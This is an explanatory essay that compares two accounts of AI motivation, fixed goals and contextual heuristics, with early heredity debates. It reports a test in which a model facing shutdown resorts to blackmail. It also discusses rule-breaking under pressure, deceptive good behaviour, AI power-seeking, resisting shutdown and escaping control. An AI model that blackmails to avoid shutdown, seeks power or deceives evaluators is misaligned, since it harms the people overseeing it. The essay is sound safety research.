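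### Changes in behaviour without a change of goal

Jhaveri and colleagues cite experiments that alter a model's internal state without changing its instructions. In one, researchers told a model that it faced shutdown and gave it an opportunity to prevent this by blackmail. When they strengthened a pattern of activity in the network associated with desperation, the rate of blackmail rose from 22% to 72%, although neither the model's apparent goal nor its information had changed. In their own work with Google's Gemma 3, Jhaveri and colleagues found that repeatedly rejecting the model's answers made it break rules more often, even without direct manipulation of its internal activity.

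A fixed goal alone cannot explain these changes, so they support the contextual-heuristics account. But a person can cut corners under pressure without having acquired a new goal, and many of the largest effects came from researchers altering the network's activity directly. States that arise naturally seem weaker. Jhaveri and colleagues report that a little further training removed Gemma's signs of frustration, and they expect future models to have more coherent goals and more robust internal states.

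## Whether the accounts of AI motivation could be reconciled as the accounts of heredity were

Language models behave consistently in some tests, while in others their behavior changes with the context, so both accounts of AI motivation could be partly right, as both sides were about heredity. Many contextual heuristics might add up to something that looks like a single goal, much as many hereditary factors add up to a smooth range of heights. But the comparison is loose unless there are AI equivalents of the four things that made Fisher's 1918 result possible.

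| What Fisher's result needed | In heredity | For AI motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims at different levels | Pearson described populations and Bateson described individual crosses | One account would describe overall behaviour and the other its parts |
| A rule for combining units | The effects of factors add up | A rule would predict a choice from the heuristics active at the time |
| A measurement that separates causes | Dominance and environment affect siblings' resemblance differently | Goals and contexts would affect some measurement differently |
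| Experiments that isolate units | Factors separate in predictable ratios in crosses | Researchers would isolate a heuristic and predict its effects |

Published comparisons between AI and genetics address other questions. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats successive AI models as generations. Training a new model on the average of several parents' outputs resembles blending inheritance and cancels the benefit of having several parents. Combining models in a way that keeps each parent's strongest contribution preserves the benefit. These results are about abilities, not motives. *Model Medicine* (2026) compares a model's weights (the numbers set by training) to genes, and its instructions and surroundings to an environment.

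### Claims at different levels

The unified-goal account can be a claim about behaviour or about mechanism. The behavioural claim is that one ranking of outcomes predicts most of what a system chooses. This is compatible with the heuristics account, because a collection of heuristics could produce such choices. The two accounts are rivals if the claim is that the system represents an end and works out how to reach it, since a system with consistent habits need not do this. The worry that an AI system will plan its way around obstacles depends mostly on this claim about mechanism.

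Behaviour alone may not settle that claim. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may miss its goal because it lacks the ability to reach it, and that an agent with a harmful goal may behave well when this is useful to it. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with an analysis of the network's internal representations.

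Psychologists had a similar dispute about whether stable traits or situations explain what people do. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) credits the psychologist William Fleeson with reconciling the two views in 2001 by treating a trait as a distribution of states. A sociable person is sometimes quiet, but less often than a shy person. Fleeson found that the same person's behaviour often varies more from one occasion to another than people's averages differ. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) uses a simple formula for this idea:

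behaviour = stable level + response to the situation + noise

Fleeson's solution is a good precedent for combining stability with sensitivity to context. But a stable average is not a goal, since someone can be talkative on average without trying to be. Both sides could therefore accept that a model has lasting tendencies and still disagree about whether it pursues a goal.

### A vote among a hundred heuristics

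A made-up example shows how heuristics could produce an apparent goal. Suppose a system chooses between A and B by a vote among 100 heuristics. Each independently votes +1 for A with probability 0.6 or −1 for B with probability 0.4. The system chooses A if the total is positive and B if it is negative, and splits ties evenly.

The average vote is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, so the average total is 20. The total has a standard deviation of 9.8, so a tie is about two standard deviations below the average. The system therefore chooses A about 98% of the time. It seems to have one stable preference, although each heuristic is only a little more reliable than a coin toss.

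Suppose a new context reverses the lean of 60 heuristics, so that each favours A with a probability of only 0.4. The average total drops to −4, and the system chooses A about 34% of the time. A system with a fixed goal of getting A would keep choosing it.

| Heuristics whose lean reverses | Average total | How often the system chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 98% |
| 20 | 12 | 89% |
| 40 | 4 | 66% |
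| 60 | −4 | 34% |
| 100 | −20 | 2% |

If testers tried only contexts that reverse 20 heuristics or fewer, they would see the system choose A at least 89% of the time and might reasonably conclude that it wants A.

The example depends heavily on the votes being independent. If every pair of votes had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total would rise to about 32, and the system would choose A only about 73% of the time even in the original context. Heuristics learned from the same training data could easily be correlated.

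### Whether heuristics add up

This example assumes that votes add up. The evidence on whether this happens in real networks is mixed, and most of it is about small components or writing styles, not motives.

Some results favour simply adding up separate effects. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) reports that separate effects explained 87.3% of the variance in one small language model's behaviour, and that allowing for interactions between pairs raised this to 96.8%. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), researchers disabled pairs of important neurons in two small models. The interactions were noisy and did not combine into a consistent correction, so adding up the neurons' individual effects was a fair first approximation.

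Researchers can also find a direction of activity in a network that goes with some behaviour, and push the network along it. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, found that they could add such directions together when the directions were nearly independent, but less reliably when they overlapped. The overlap can be large. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic one. (A cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for independent ones and −1 for opposites.) Adding two equally strong pushes multiplies the push along each direction by 1 plus the cosine, which is 0.55 for the concise and expert pair and 1.46 for the casual and empathetic pair.

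Other components interact much more strongly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-2-small, a small language model, completes a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone and the right answer is Mary. Three components help supply the name. Removing all three changes the model's preference for Mary by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup components take over. Removing the main components and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

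*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) uses the geneticists' word "epistasis" for such interactions. In a network trained on DNA sequences, disabling one unit raised the measure of error by 0.022 and disabling another raised it by 0.006. Disabling both raised it by about 2.04, more than 70 times the sum of the separate effects. When the researchers only partly suppressed the two units, the combined effect exceeded the sum by only 0.05. Adding separate effects may therefore work only for small disturbances, which would make it least reliable in the situations that differ most from training.

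*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) explains that testing every combination of components to find these interactions is impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. GPT-2-small has 144 components of the kind Gong and colleagues removed, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Fisher could ignore the values of individual factors because only two totals mattered. Researchers would need to find comparable totals for a network before they could predict its behaviour without tracing its parts.

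### Separating goals from contexts

Fisher could separate dominance from environment because Mendel's theory predicted the effect of each. Researchers can divide up the variance in AI behaviour, but no theory links the parts to goals or heuristics.

*Measure what Matters* (2025) contains one such division, from tests in which models responded to various scenarios under different personas. The scenario accounted for about 39% of the variance in responses and the persona for about 3.7%, leaving more than half unexplained. A system with a fixed goal would also act differently in different scenarios, so the scenario's larger share does not by itself favour contextual heuristics.

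The shares also hold only for the scenarios and personas in the sample. The scenarios contributed a variance of 0.936, the personas 0.090 and everything else about 1.38. If the scenarios' effects had been half as spread out, their variance would have been 0.234. Their share would have fallen to about 14%, and the personas' share would have risen to 5.3%, without any change in the models.

The share of variation due to genes depends on the population in the same way, but a geneticist can at least sample the people whose heights are in question. It is less clear what a representative sample of situations would be for an AI system. A random sample of users' requests would contain very few opportunities to do serious harm, which are the cases that matter most for safety. The way Hägele and colleagues divided errors has the same limitation.

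A better measurement would vary outcomes and contexts separately. If a system has a fixed goal, its choices should follow the outcomes in every context. If it has contextual heuristics, its choices should change with the context even when the outcomes stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues came close to this design, but their models may have inferred that the user wanted different things in different contexts. Researchers would need contexts that activate different heuristics without giving the model new information about what anyone wants. Such contexts would be hard to find, because language models can draw inferences from almost any detail.

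### Isolating a heuristic

Researchers have made more progress in isolating the units. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for internal features linked to five personality traits in a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into separate features. For each trait they collected 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, such as a conscientious one and a careless one.

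The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. When they reworded the reactions, the figures were 349 and 20, so the feature was not just detecting particular words. The neuroticism feature did less well, and the gap between its two counts shrank from 274 to 151 after rewording. The researchers then strengthened or weakened the features while the model gave advice in a separate set of situations, and its choices shifted in both directions.

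Researchers can alter a feature in a network directly, which Bateson could never do with a factor, so in one respect their method is more powerful than a cross. But Mendel's theory predicted exact ratios, and there is no such prediction for a feature in a network. The result also fits either account of motivation, since a tendency looks like a heuristic if a researcher can isolate it and more like a stable aim if it influences choices across many situations.

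Gong and colleagues' backup components have a closer parallel in Mendelian genetics, the recessive allele hidden in a hybrid. They prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers only test each component separately in the intact network. They therefore remove the main components and measure how much more each remaining one then matters. This method ranked a real backup above another component about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best standard method that examined only the intact network. But researchers must know which main components to remove, and nobody has a comparable list for a model's motives.

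### Heuristics that turn into goals

Some AI safety researchers expect heuristics to become goals through reflection. *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The essay compares this to the way Newton's mechanics became a special case of relativity. Its clearest human example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, someone who cares mainly about maximising welfare. An AI system that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might similarly come to value power over the world.

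The essay presents this as a trade-off between simplicity and keeping existing values. Training tends to favour simple solutions, but it also changes a network gradually, which helps preserve the values it already has. Conversely, a system that values resources in general might come to value only money if its further training takes place where money is the only resource.

This proposal is broadly consistent with shard theory, but it adds that some shards may lose nearly all their influence. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means to an end, and start lying whenever it seems useful.

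One commenter on the essay asks why an agent that cares about three things would rewrite itself to care about a fourth. If the fourth is a good summary of the others, the agent can use it as a shortcut and still check its plans against what it originally cared about. The author replies that the original values are often too vague to check against. For example, a person whose two moral rules conflict has no settled answer until some broader principle provides one.

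The reply is good for cases of conflict, but it doesn't show that the broader principle will prevail everywhere else. People can also settle a conflict by adding an exception to a rule. As the essay acknowledges, they seldom feel an urge to systematise their taste in food, and AI systems may systematise their values less than people do.

Systematisation would reconcile the two accounts differently from Fisher. In the voting example, a system that reflected on its past choices might conclude that it wants A, and keep choosing A even after 60 of its heuristics had reversed. The contextual-heuristics account would then be true early in the system's development and the unified-goal account later, whereas in heredity both descriptions are true at the same time. A heuristic also might not survive being absorbed into a goal, unlike an allele, which comes out of a hybrid unchanged.

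### Seeking power without a single goal

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think it is too optimistic to consider a system made of heuristics safer than one with a single goal on the grounds that it has no overriding reason to gain power. They argue that future systems that outperform people at virtually every intellectual task will probably be able to plan, even if training gives them competing heuristics. Training scores only what a network does, so planning may develop inside it. A system that plans can work out that money, influence and protection from shutdown help with many different aims.

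They also argue that heuristics could lead to power-seeking without any planning. Training strengthens useful heuristics, and gaining power is often useful. Many people would probably take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and some of them might do it out of learned habits rather than a plan.

The argument from planning is the stronger of the two. A heuristic useful in training might not be active when a new opportunity for power arises, or might not help there. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite a mathematical result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, but this result applies to systems that choose optimally, and a system guided by heuristics may be far from optimal. They accept that such systems may be less prone to extreme power-seeking, and suggest research on building AI that follows heuristics without planning. But evidence that a model's motives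 vary with context is not enough to establish that the model is safe.

### Unfamiliar situations

The two accounts of AI motivation differ most in their predictions about situations where researchers have the least evidence. In the voting example, they make the same prediction in the familiar context and very different ones after 60 heuristics reverse. The relevant evidence was easier to get for heredity, because Fisher mainly needed to explain resemblance in families like those Pearson had already measured, and breeders could create unusual combinations of factors safely and in large numbers.

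Developers can't safely give a powerful AI system a real chance to escape their control to see what it does. They can describe or simulate such a situation, but the results may not carry over to a real one. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the internal states behind a model's answers probably differ from those that drive its actions as an agent. A model may detect that it is reading a description, and small changes in wording can alter its answers considerably.

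Systematisation would make this problem worse. According to *Value systematization*, an unfamiliar situation might prompt a system to reorganise its values, much as a politician might think seriously about how to use power only after winning an election. Tests run before then could measure the system's values accurately and still fail to predict what it would do afterwards.

### Other possible outcomes

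The evidence might clearly favor one account over the other. The unified-goal account would be much better supported if researchers found a representation of the same end in a model and showed that changing it redirected the model's plans in every context they tried. The contextual-heuristics account would be much better supported if they could predict the model's choices from parts that were active only in particular contexts, and found no shared end that affected all of them. Either result would have to hold in contexts the researchers had not used to find the representation or the parts.

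Both accounts might also be wrong about language models. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that these models have no goals of their own. In his view, living things acquired drives because they had to maintain themselves to survive, whereas a language model takes its goals from users' prompts. He also argues that nothing could compute a complete utility function for the real world, because the variables interact and have too many combinations to evaluate.

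His point about combinations is persuasive if the interactions are strong. A hundred yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, but if their effects simply add, 100 weights are enough to rank every combination. An agent could also pursue a rough goal without a complete utility function. And a goal from a user's prompt can still be dangerous if the model pursues it through harmful means.

Finally, each account might fit different systems. Peas, mice and people all inherit factors by segregation, so Cuénot's results with mice could support Mendel's with peas. AI systems have no such common mechanism of motivation, since developers can change how they train each new model. A small network in a maze may have little more than a few competing tendencies, while an agent trained on projects lasting several days may plan towards a single goal. The same model could also fit the contextual-heuristics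 account in conversation and the unified-goal account during a long task. Shan's objection to sorting early geneticists into two camps would then apply to AI systems too, and researchers would have to test each kind of system separately.
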